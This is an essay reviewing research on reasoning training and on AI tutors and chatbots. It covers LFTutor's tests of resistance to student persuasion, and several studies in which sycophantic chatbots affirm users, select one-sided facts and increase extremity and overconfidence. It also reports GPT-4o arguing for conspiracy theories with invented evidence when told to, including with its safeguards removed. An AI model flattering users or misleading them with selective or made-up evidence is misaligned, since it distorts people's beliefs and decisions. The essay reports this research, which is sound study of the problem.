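Students chose their own training dates, so the comparison was not random, and those who had trained did somewhat better on the Cognitive Reflection Test. To check whether better decision makers had simply signed up earlier, Sellier and colleagues looked only at the 94 students who played the game within three days before or after the exercise, and who were therefore likely to be similar. The gap was larger in this group, where 48.0% of those who had already trained chose to race, against 72.7% of those who had not. How long the effect lasts is less certain.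 Among the 57 students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. That does not differ significantly from the 56.8% among those who had trained within 11 days, but with so few students, the effect could have faded considerably without producing a significant difference.

This is the best evidence that a lesson on bias can change a decision when nobody mentions bias. But the case was invented and the students had no previous attachment to racing, so the study could not show whether training made them more or less even-handed about their own convictions. It is also a weak test of whether training made them more distrustful in general, because the right answer was to withdraw, which is also what someone would do if the game had merely made them more cautious. The trained students were less confident in whichever decision they made. Their written reasons are evidence against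 this explanation, but a second case in which racing was the right choice would have tested it better.

### Lessons that make people distrust everything

Studies of misinformation have looked at general distrust more closely because they usually include both true and false items. In the online game *Bad News*, players take the role of someone who spreads false stories and learn techniques such as impersonating experts, stirring up emotion and discrediting critics. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about false claims during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both games are based on inoculation, the idea that exposure to a weak dose of manipulation helps people resist it later. Several studies found that players rated false news as less reliable after playing.

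In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (2023), Modirrousta-Galian and Higham objected that such a result could mean either that players became better at telling true from false or that they became more inclined to call everything false. Suppose a learner rejects 70% of false headlines and 20% of true ones before the game, then 80% and 30% afterwards. The learner catches more false headlines but is no better at telling them apart from true ones. The standard measure of this ability is discrimination sensitivity, or d′, which converts each percentage to a position on a normal curve and takes the difference. In this example, d′ is 1.37 both before and after the game.

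Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier studies with a method that can show whether players got better at spotting false news or just became more suspicious of all news. When the true and false items were comparable, neither game made players better at telling them apart. Players called more news false, including true news.

Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar drawback with other kinds of lesson. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, they tested fact-checks, tips for spotting false news and media coverage of misinformation in survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These interventions made people less likely to believe false claims but also less likely to believe true ones.

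How bad this is depends on what people normally read. Suppose that only five of every hundred headlines a learner sees are false. If the learner goes from rejecting 70% of false headlines and 20% of true ones to rejecting 80% and 30%, they reject an average of 0.5 more false headlines per hundred and 9.5 more true ones. If half the headlines were false, they would reject five more of each, and some people might accept that trade-off if false stories do more harm than missed true ones. A fallacy course can cause the same problem if every exercise contains a fallacy, because students soon learn that the right answer is always to object.

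Defenders of the games have responded with better evidence and better games. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon and colleagues, 2025) covered 33 inoculation experiments and about 37,000 participants. It found that, on average, the lessons helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more inclined to call news unreliable in general. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* (Leder and colleagues, 2024) found that players became better at telling the two apart if they practised on examples afterwards and received feedback.

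Most of the evidence on inoculation supports its defenders, so teaching people about manipulation need not cause general distrust, though some lessons risk it. Hoes and colleagues' findings still hold for fact-checks and tips, which most people are far more likely to encounter than a game. The feedback result also agrees with the experiments on logic and the detective game, where people improved after practising and learning which answers they got wrong.

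These misinformation studies all measured belief in true items as well as false ones, so they could detect general distrust. But their overall averages could not show whether the distrust was one-sided. If a lesson makes people ten points more likely on average to reject true headlines, the increase could be ten points for both sides' headlines, or twenty points for the opposing side's and zero for their own side's.

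## How AI reasoning tutors work and what has been tested

In the lessons that helped most in those experiments, people practiced and then were told what they had got wrong. One teacher can teach only a few students this way at a time, whereas a language model can teach anyone with a phone. But the model has to find the weak point in what the learner says and keep pressing it when the learner objects, and ordinary chatbots have been bad at both.

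Shi and colleagues, who built LFTutor at ETH Zurich, first looked for these failings. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play both a teacher and a student who believed a fallacious text, and three annotators read 100 of the conversations. In 85% of them, the teacher came to agree with the student, a form of sycophancy. In 90%, it gave general advice, such as considering the broader context, without connecting it to the fallacy in the text.

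### How LFTutor works

LFTutor uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's method of breaking down arguments. The claim is the argument's conclusion, the grounds are its evidence, and the warrant is the assumption that connects the two. In the letter against Thompson, the claim is that the council should reject her plan for the wetland, and the grounds are that police arrested her for hunting without a licence. The unstated warrant is that someone who hunts without a licence cannot have a good plan, and its flaw is fairly obvious once it is stated.

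LFTutor applies the same analysis to the learner's defence of the text. For example, Ruth might defend the letter by replying that Thompson has no respect for rules, so nobody should trust her plan.

LFTutor first checks this reply against a list of the points it and Ruth have already disagreed on. Her point is new, so LFTutor adds it to the list. If she had repeated an old point with an old example, LFTutor would have skipped the next two steps and asked her for something new.

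It then works out what the reply needs, which Shi and colleagues call detecting the learner's intent. A language model answers four yes-or-no questions: whether Ruth is asking for an explanation, whether her argument lacks evidence, whether it needs further assumptions, and whether it contains a clear logical flaw. Here the model might answer yes to two of them, because Ruth has given no evidence that Thompson ignores building rules, and a plan can be good even if nobody trusts the person who wrote it.

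LFTutor can explain, ask for evidence, question an assumption or refute the argument, but it does only one of these per reply, in that order of priority. So it asks Ruth for evidence and leaves the logical flaw for later. The aim is for her to build a complete argument before the tutor attacks it.

Finally, the model drafts a reply of no more than 60 words, perhaps asking whether Ruth knows of any planning rule that Thompson has broken. Another model checks that the draft asks for evidence and that the question bears on whether the letter's argument is valid. If the draft fails, LFTutor rewrites it.

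Shi and colleagues tested these parts by removing or changing them one at a time, using 100 texts. Without the final check, LFTutor asked for evidence in 55% of conversations, down from 96%. When they let it use several strategies in one reply, it held its position in 61% of conversations, down from 88%.

LFTutor is also instructed not to name fallacies, because unfamiliar terms might confuse learners, so Ruth could finish the lesson without meeting the words "ad hominem". That may be an advantage, since Yudkowsky worried that people would use such labels as ammunition, but it may also make it harder for her to recognise the same mistake in the next letter. Shi and colleagues do not discuss the possible advantage, and their experiments did not test either effect.

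### Tests of the tutor's conduct

For the main test, Shi and colleagues generated 1,000 conversations with each of three tutors. GPT-4o played the student, who believed that an excerpt from an American presidential debate was sound. The first tutor had a simple instruction to convince the student that the excerpt was invalid. The second had the same instruction and a list of common teaching faults to avoid. The third was LFTutor. A separate model, QwQ-32B, then judged whether each conversation was free of eight faults.

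On average, the plainly prompted tutor passed 31.2% of these checks, the one with the list of faults passed 61.5%, and LFTutor passed 84.5%. For six of the checks, the table gives the percentage of conversations in which each tutor passed.

| What the tutor did | Plain prompt | Prompt with list of faults | LFTutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held its position | 8.7 | 48.1 | 87.9 |
| Asked for evidence | 11.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
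| Challenged the student's argument | 54.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Stayed on the topic | 69.3 | 74.0 | 84.6 |
| Left no fallacy term unexplained | 49.2 | 27.6 | 95.0 |
| Led the discussion | 4.4 | 41.5 | 43.6 |

Giving GPT-4o a list of faults was enough to make it ask for evidence and argue back. But in long conversations it gradually let the student take over, and it agreed with the student about half the time. LFTutor was much harder to persuade. Even when the simulated student was told to be as persuasive as possible, LFTutor held its position in 84.0% of conversations, compared with 37.3% for GPT-4o with the list. LFTutor was no better at leading the discussion, which both tutors did in fewer than half of their conversations.

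LFTutor's advantage over a plainly prompted tutor was much smaller with a better underlying model. In a test on 200 excerpts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the plainly prompted tutor averaged 79.5% and LFTutor 87.9%. The plain version was better at staying on topic (97% against 86%) and at not repeating the student's words (98% against 62%). Language models have improved a lot since then, so a short instruction may now achieve most of what LFTutor's extra components were built to do.

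Shi and colleagues also tested LFTutor with people. They showed 59 volunteers five excerpts containing fallacies that were hard to detect, and kept the two that most volunteers thought were free of fallacies. They then recruited 20 people who had judged those two excerpts valid. Each person debated LFTutor and the plainly prompted tutor for five to ten rounds each, then rated both. LFTutor scored 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the plain tutor scored 3.35. Six participants said the plain tutor was easy to persuade.

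These results cover how the tutor behaved and what people thought of it. They don't show how much participants learned, because no one tested their ability to find fallacies before or after the conversations. Ruth could give LFTutor top marks and then look for fallacies only in letters attacking Reed.

The researchers also told participants to play someone who saw no fallacy in the excerpt, and told the tutor that there was one, so the learner was wrong from the start. They removed the candidates' names, which makes it harder for learners to tell which side an excerpt is on. This is sensible for protecting privacy, but it means the trial provides little evidence about people defending a party or a cause they care about.

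### When the learner has a point

The sample conversations in the appendices raise a more serious problem. In one excerpt, a candidate said America won the Cold War because it invested in national security. The simulated student argued that the speaker meant investment was a crucial factor, not the only one. The tutor with the list of faults eventually agreed that the argument could hold on that reading. LFTutor, given the same excerpt, did not agree and asked for an example in which investment had been decisive without other influences.

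By the test's standards, the tutor that agreed made a mistake, but the student's reading is quite reasonable. Someone who says a dropped cigarette burned down a house is not denying that the curtains were flammable.

Something similar happened with one of the human participants. The excerpt said that a president had rushed the country into a war and left it less safe than it ought to be. The participant thought this was about Ukraine, although the debates in the collection end in 2020, and LFTutor did not correct the mistake. The participant later said that the president's actions were one of the main causes, not the only one, and that nobody could analyse every factor in international politics. LFTutor replied that the argument still needed evidence that these actions alone had made the country much less safe.

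Hardly any political argument could meet that standard. This illustrates the Fallacy Fork, the objection that a definition of a fallacy either misses most real arguments or also condemns reasonable ones. Nobody can rule out every other cause, so a learner who accepted the lesson would have what Yudkowsky calls a Fully General Counterargument. Ruth could use it against any evidence that Thompson's plan would help the town, then forget it when she read that the plan would cause a flood.

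Holding a position is good in a tutor only when the position is right. Human annotators had labelled every excerpt in the main test as fallacious, so a tutor that never conceded anything would have scored well on that measure. Shi and colleagues partly recognise the problem and advise using LFTutor only on established examples of fallacies, which they think leave no room for other interpretations. The Cold War excerpt suggests that even established examples sometimes leave such room, and the letters that a learner like Ruth most wants to discuss will rarely have an agreed answer.

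### Questions instead of explanations

LFTutor's use of questions has some experimental support. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. (The MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, lists 210 participants.) Some participants had no help, some saw an AI system's explanation of why a statement was or was not valid, and others saw the same information phrased as a question.

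For the letter against Thompson, an explanation might be "Thompson's arrest does not show that her plan is bad." The question might be "If the police arrested Thompson for hunting, does it follow that her plan is bad?" The question contains the same hint but leaves the learner to draw the conclusion.

People who saw questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who saw explanations or nothing. They also felt more need to check other sources before making up their minds. Their advantage over people who saw explanations is impressive because the explanations were always correct, so participants could have done very well by believing them.

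A greater wish to check statements is welcome if it applies to all of them, but Danry and colleagues' main comparison does not separate statements people agreed with from statements they disliked. The gain they report is for flawed statements, which people would also catch more often if they had merely become more suspicious. The experiment also does not show what happens when the AI system is wrong. A leading question about a sound argument could lead a learner to abandon a correct judgement. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for software designers, recommends the technique to stop people relying too much on AI, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them on their own users.

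The large AI companies have built the same idea into their general products. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude, OpenAI a study mode for ChatGPT and Google a Guided Learning mode for Gemini. All three were designed to lead students towards an answer with questions and hints instead of giving it immediately. They are meant for any school subject, and a student who tires of the questions can switch back to the ordinary chatbot.

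Other tools work on whatever people are reading. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser extension that marks common fallacies in online comments, suggests searches to help check them and asks the reader questions. Its language model identified fallacies with an average accuracy of 84%. At that accuracy, many of its warnings could be mistaken if most comments contain no fallacy. For example, if 20 in every 100 comments contained a fallacy and the extension was right 84% of the time about both kinds, it would mark about 17 comments with fallacies and 13 without, so more than two in five of its warnings would be mistaken.

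Readers would then have to decide which warnings to believe, and a motivated reader could believe only the ones that suit their side. Ruth could dismiss a warning about her own side's comment as a software error, then accept the next one, about the other side's, without question. *Iffy-Or-Not* raises different concerns, namely that readers may depend on the tool too much, feel overloaded, or assume that any comment without a warning is sound.

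### Reasoning training with and without ChatGPT

Students who can get a chatbot to write their answers may see little reason to use a reasoning skill. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers from OpenAI and Bocconi University, tested this in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* They randomly assigned 13 classes, with a total of 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management, to receive training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both or neither.

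The training was a short game of 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city, with worked examples and feedback on every answer. It taught students to set out causes and effects in order, to explain why a cause should have its effect, and to say what would show that they were wrong. The other classes answered the same questions without the examples or feedback. Everyone then recommended ways for a university to sell more branded merchandise to its alumni. Twenty master's students scored the recommendations from 1 to 5 without knowing which group each came from.

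ChatGPT raised the scores by 0.86 points, from about 2.09 in the group that had neither ChatGPT nor the training. The training did not raise scores, with or without ChatGPT, and may have lowered them slightly.

But the training did change how students reasoned. Trained students were more likely to explain why their idea should work (by about 0.55 standard deviations) and to say when it would fail (by about 0.85). For instance, a student might add that an expensive range would not sell to recent graduates on low salaries. The trained students' ideas were also more varied. ChatGPT alone had little effect on any of these measures, and trained students still used what they had learned when ChatGPT was available.

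The raters gave no credit for such reasoning, so the scores did not rise. Recommendations that included the conditions under which they might fail tended to score lower, as did those with unusual ideas. A school that judged this course by its students' marks would conclude that it had not worked.

Saying what would prove you wrong is close to actively open-minded thinking, so it is encouraging that a short game could teach it. But the experiment did not show whether students would do it unprompted, because the researchers reminded the trained students, and only them, to use the game's skills just before the task. That reminder may explain much of the effect, since Drummond and Fischhoff had found that bringing scientific reasoning to mind reduced myside bias only when they also told people to apply it. It is also easy to admit that a plan for selling sweatshirts might fail, and the experiment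 included no subject on which students had a side to defend. With only three or four classes in each group, differences between classes could have affected the results more than the large number of students suggests.

### Conversations about disputed issues

As of December 2026, no published trial seems to have used an AI tutor to teach people to analyse arguments and then tested whether they judged both sides of a political or personal dispute by the same standard. Several recent experiments resemble such a trial in some respects.

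*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) measured myside bias, but with an ordinary chatbot rather than a tutor. Participants wrote about whether a city should accept a $19 million offer. Among those given enough time, people who could use the chatbot only towards the end showed less myside bias than people who never could, and made about as many arguments. Of the 48 people in the late-access group, 15 became less biased while they had the chatbot.

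One participant, who wanted help strengthening their argument, asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the offer, and it listed points on both sides. This is an easy and fairly promising way to make writing less one-sided. But a writer can add opposing points from a chatbot's list without getting better at thinking of them, and a test without the chatbot would be needed to show whether the writer had improved. Participants also had no prior loyalty to Hallman or the city.

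Experiments on real political issues have mostly measured something other than whether people can recognise a bad argument for a conclusion they like, and neither of the two studies described here was designed to test that. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) assigned people to argue for their own side or the opposing one against an AI partner for about 16 minutes, and measured their attitudes, their ability to see other perspectives and how far they reflected critically. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) began with 1,983 American partisans, who each chose an issue that mattered to them. It tested whether polarisation falls after a chatbot conversation in which participants meet disagreement from their own side or agreement from the other.

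The largest of these studies is *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. In the main condition, an AI system asked people questions that prompted them to set out the arguments for their position. In one comparison group, an AI system only corrected people's grammar. The issues included gun regulation, abortion and voter ID laws.

People with extreme positions became more moderate after the questioning. In the second experiment, they also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Defending their own views seems to have made them less extreme, although Little and Nunnari's experiment with assigned sides suggests it could have entrenched those views. The difference may be that the system questioned people and did not set them up to win a debate. People who were less confident at the start and those who had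 little contact with the other party moderated the most.

People can moderate their opinions and still judge arguments unfairly. Ruth might go from strongly to mildly opposing Thompson's plan and still accept the personal attack on Thompson while rejecting the one on Reed. Someone with good evidence for an extreme position might have no reason to moderate it. The transcripts suggest that people moved because they considered other perspectives more, rather than because their arguments improved. A month later, some of the effects had lasted and others had not. The effects had also barely spread to issues that participants had not discussed, so participants do not seem to have picked up a habit that they would apply to other disputes.

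## Whether AI tutors make one-sided reasoning worse

No trial has directly tested whether AI tutors make learners more one-sided, so the concern rests on ways they might. Learners might ask the tutor only about arguments they already dislike. The tutor might agree with whatever they say, or supply objections they would never have thought of alone. Finishing the lessons might also make learners much more confident but only slightly more accurate.

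The evidence for these possibilities is uneven, and most of it comes from ordinary chatbots.

| How a tutor could make learners more one-sided | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Learners submit mostly opposing-side arguments | Partly measured, in web searches |
| The tutor agrees with the learner | Measured in general chatbots, not in tutors |
| The tutor supplies objections at almost no effort | Conjectural |
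| Confidence rises faster than accuracy | Partly measured, in a number puzzle |

### What learners choose to submit

Suppose Ruth's local paper prints 20 letters for Thompson's plan and 20 against it, and half the letters on each side contain a fallacy. The letters for the plan annoy Ruth, so she pastes 12 of them into her tutor, but only two of the letters against it. If her choices are typical of each side and the tutor makes no mistakes, it will find six fallacies on Thompson's side and one on her own. Ruth could easily conclude that Thompson's supporters argue worse than Reed's. She will also have practised criticising Thompson's side six times as much as her own.

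Making the tutor more accurate or less flattering would not help, because everything it told Ruth was true. She would have to remember that she chose the letters, and compare six out of 12 with one out of two.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe research by Leung and Urminsky in which people searching the web often typed queries that fitted what they already suspected, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The searchers neither recognised this bias nor corrected for it. Learners may well do the same when they choose which arguments to submit to a tutor, but no published study seems to have measured this. A tutor that sets its own exercises would avoid the problem.

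### Chatbots that agree with their users

The most relevant evidence on political opinions comes from three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions, and a fourth talked to it about cats and dogs.

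*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the chat about pets did. These changes are small, but they came from a single short conversation. The affirming chatbot had been told to flatter people, and GPT-4o without special instructions did not make their attitudes significantly more extreme.

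In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of validation and facts separately. When both chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the affirming one ended up more extreme than those who talked to the disagreeable one. When neither gave facts, there was no such difference. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the one-sided choice of facts changed people's attitudes. Removing all the compliments from a tutor might therefore not prevent the harm. A tutor that never praises Ruth but lists five real drawbacks of Thompson's plan and none of its benefits could still make her more extreme.

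An AI's agreement has larger effects on how people see their own quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. On seven-point scales, those who read the supportive reply felt about 2.1 points more in the right and were about 1.3 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot, and the differences were smaller, at about 1.0 and 0.5 points.

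The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* (2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. It made no detectable difference whether participants thought the reply came from an AI system or from a person.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the agreeable chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or their point of view. This is close to one-sided reasoning, but the finding describes the chatbot's replies, not what participants thought.

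These experiments compared a chatbot that took people's side with one that did not, but they had no group without AI. Suppose people in the second experiment would have rated themselves 4 out of 7 without any advice. The one-point difference could mean that the agreeable chatbot raised their ratings to 5, or that the other chatbot lowered them to 3. In the second case, the agreeable chatbot would have done no harm, and the other would have made people more willing to see their own faults.

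*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, the two chatbots had almost the same effect on intellectual humility (d = 0.01).

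### How selected evidence misleads a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead people who don't want to reach a particular conclusion. This happens when the chatbot picks examples to fit a person's guess and the person treats them as a fair sample.

Suppose Ruth wants to know what share of the letters for Thompson's plan contain a fallacy. She thinks it is either 80% or 50%, and considers both equally likely. The true figure is 50%. She tells a chatbot that her guess is 80% and asks for ten letters. A sycophantic chatbot gives her eight with a fallacy and two without, which is what she would expect to see if her guess were right.

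A letter with a fallacy is 1.6 times as likely if the answer is 80% as if it is 50% (0.8/0.5), and a sound letter is 0.4 times as likely (0.2/0.5). After eight letters with fallacies and two sound ones, the odds in favour of Ruth's guess are 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9 to 1, and her confidence rises from 50% to 87%. If the chatbot had picked the letters at random, she would probably have seen about five of each kind. With exactly five of each, the odds would have been 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.11 to 1, and her confidence in the wrong answer would have fallen to about 10%.

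All ten letters are real and Ruth's arithmetic is correct, but she has learned nothing about the letters because the chatbot chose which ones to show her based only on her guess. If she had guessed 50%, the right answer, it would have shown her five of each, and she would have become just as confident without good reason.

Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average across many such learners, beliefs do not move towards the truth. For example, 100 learners might start where Ruth did, with half guessing 80% and half guessing 50%. Each receives one letter chosen to fit their guess. About 65 of them see a fallacy, and their belief in the 80% figure rises from 50% to 62%. The other 35 see a sound letter, and their belief falls to 29%. The average belief is still 50%. With more letters, each learner becomes surer of whatever they guessed at the start.

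United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which the user's idea also changes. The chatbot affirms a hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot affirms that too. This user is also perfectly rational, so the spiral can occur without gullibility or motivated reasoning.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. They gave a guess and a confidence rating in each of three rounds, and between rounds a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. If someone guessed that the numbers go up by two, 8-10-12 would fit the guess and 2-8-14 would contradict it, though both follow the true rule.

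| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions about what to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot affected people much the same way without special instructions as when it was told to confirm their guesses. Another group used a chatbot told to be enthusiastic and make them feel clever, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. So praise does not seem to explain why the ordinary chatbot did badly. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding that the choice of facts matters more than flattery.

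Contradicting people's guesses helped only about half as many people as showing them random numbers did, possibly because a contradicting sequence such as 2-8-14 still goes up in equal steps, so a person can give up one wrong guess and move to another. A random sequence such as 14-2-8 rules out both guesses. A tutor that always argues against the learner may therefore teach less than one that shows a fair sample of arguments.

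The difference between fitting and contradicting people's guesses was statistically significant for their confidence, but not for whether they found the rule. People also have no stake in a rule about even numbers. Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker on political topics, because people's beliefs are harder to shift, or stronger, because companies train chatbots to avoid giving offence.

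### Easy objections and unearned confidence

Taber and Lodge thought that their less knowledgeable students were less biased partly because they did not know enough to defend their opinions. A chatbot can supply the arguments such students lack. In the experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots made about 35 claims per conversation, about 12 of which were checkable and bore directly on the topic. Few people could produce that many points unaided. If a lack of ready objections keeps some people fairly even-handed, an AI tutor could make them as one-sided as the most knowledgeable students.

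The claim that AI tutors make one-sided reasoning worse remains conjecture. Learners can ask a tutor for objections to arguments they like as easily as to arguments they dislike, and those who do both might become more even-handed. The effect depends on which arguments learners ask the tutor to challenge, and no published study seems to have recorded this in fallacy lessons.

There is somewhat more evidence about confidence. In the number puzzle, people using the ordinary chatbot became more confident, although hardly any found the rule. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind over three weeks.

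Completing a course might itself give people a reason to feel expert, but none of this research involved doing so. Suppose a learner's accuracy in judging arguments rises from 60% to 70%, while their confidence rises from 65% to 90%. They reason better but now overestimate their accuracy by 20 points instead of five, so they may see less need to check their own side's arguments. But a lesson can also lower people's opinion of themselves, as the detective game did when it reduced players' bias blind spot.

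### Advice that brings people closer together

Sycophantic advice does not always push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30. In one, participants chose how much of $3 to share with a stranger. In another, they estimated how likely something was given new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some of their final choices immediately and others after talking with a chatbot for up to four minutes.

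The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. But people who had started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot, or about a fifth of the distance between them. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

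Another version of the chatbot was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. It left people about as far apart as they were without advice. So sycophancy had an effect, but in the ordinary chatbot the useful information outweighed it. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate.

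Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to flatter them and make allowances for it. Ruth would not have been misled about the letters if she had known how the chatbot chose them. In support of the suggestion, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. Convergence was also greater when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. It was unrelated to how many questions the chatbot asked, although these chatbots were giving advice and not trying to teach by questioning.

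This seems to contradict the number puzzle, where an ordinary chatbot kept people from the truth, but that chatbot mostly showed people examples that fitted their guesses. In Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations, 38% of the considerations went against the user, which gave someone who had thought of no opposing reasons a more balanced mix than they had before.

The result is encouraging for tutors, but it mostly covers decisions that were new to people. They didn't risk their friends' disapproval over a question like how to share $3. Two people's views can also converge because both follow the same advice, even if neither judges the other's arguments more fairly.

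### AI that answers people's own reasons

A chatbot can ask people why they believe something, while someone writing a leaflet has to guess. For example, two people may both believe the moon landings were faked, one because of the shadows in the photographs and the other because of the flag, and they need different answers.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used this advantage to test why corrections so often fail. Many psychologists think that people hold conspiracy beliefs because these satisfy psychological needs, so evidence does little to change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that the evidence had not been convincing or specific enough. They had believers discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, and the chatbot answered each person's own reasons. The control group discussed something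 unrelated.

Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. It occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. People also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed.

*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had told the journal they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and again show a reduction of about 20%, so the main result stands.

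Later experiments support it. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Talking with an AI system that checked each person's own claims lowered their confidence in those claims more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. *Just the facts* reports that the effect on conspiracy beliefs persisted through most changes to how the chatbot held the conversation. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* found that the method works even when people don't know they are talking to a machine. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, extended the method to theories about events that are still developing.

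Many of the participants changed their minds, even though they had their own reasons ready and an opponent to test them against. These results count against the idea that arguing only makes people hold their views more strongly.

But AI can also persuade people of false things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told GPT-4o to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against a theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for one. With its normal safeguards, it lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9.

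One person who was 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour became 99% sure after GPT-4o argued for it with invented evidence. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, that person's certainty fell to 10%. Corrections generally worked, and in the experiment without safeguards they left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. In that experiment, large changes of mind were also more common towards the truth, with 16% of people moving by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

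When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting false theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. GPT-4o's 4.6-point effect is still a concern for AI tutoring. Only 5.9% of the claims in those conversations were clearly false, so some of the effect probably came from accurate statements chosen to support one side, as in the example of Ruth and the ten letters.

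Being able to answer a person's own reasons therefore helps a chatbot whichever side it argues. Participants showed little sign of noticing when the chatbot misled them. In the first experiment, they thought the chatbot arguing for conspiracy theories was more collaborative and made stronger arguments than the one arguing against the theories. They rated the two as about equally unbiased.

### Why a tutor may differ from a chatbot

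A well-designed tutor is probably less of a danger than the experiments on sycophancy suggest. A tutor does not have to agree with its learners. LFTutor, for example, seldom gave in to a student who defended a fallacy. Designers can also choose exercises that show learners as many arguments against their own side as for it. In addition, people who start a lesson presumably expect correction, whereas many people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel want sympathy.

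But people may not like a tutor that challenges them. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Ruth could therefore trust her tutor when it criticised Thompson's supporters and call it biased when it criticised Reed's. She would again be applying critical thinking selectively, this time to the tutor.

In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four chatbots. One chatbot had instructions to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test, where a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, it was 81.9% accurate, compared with 59.6% for an ordinary chatbot. But people found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. It was more likely than the ordinary chatbot to lower people's confidence in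 their opinions, but there was no significant difference in how often they changed them. With only about 50 people per chatbot, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

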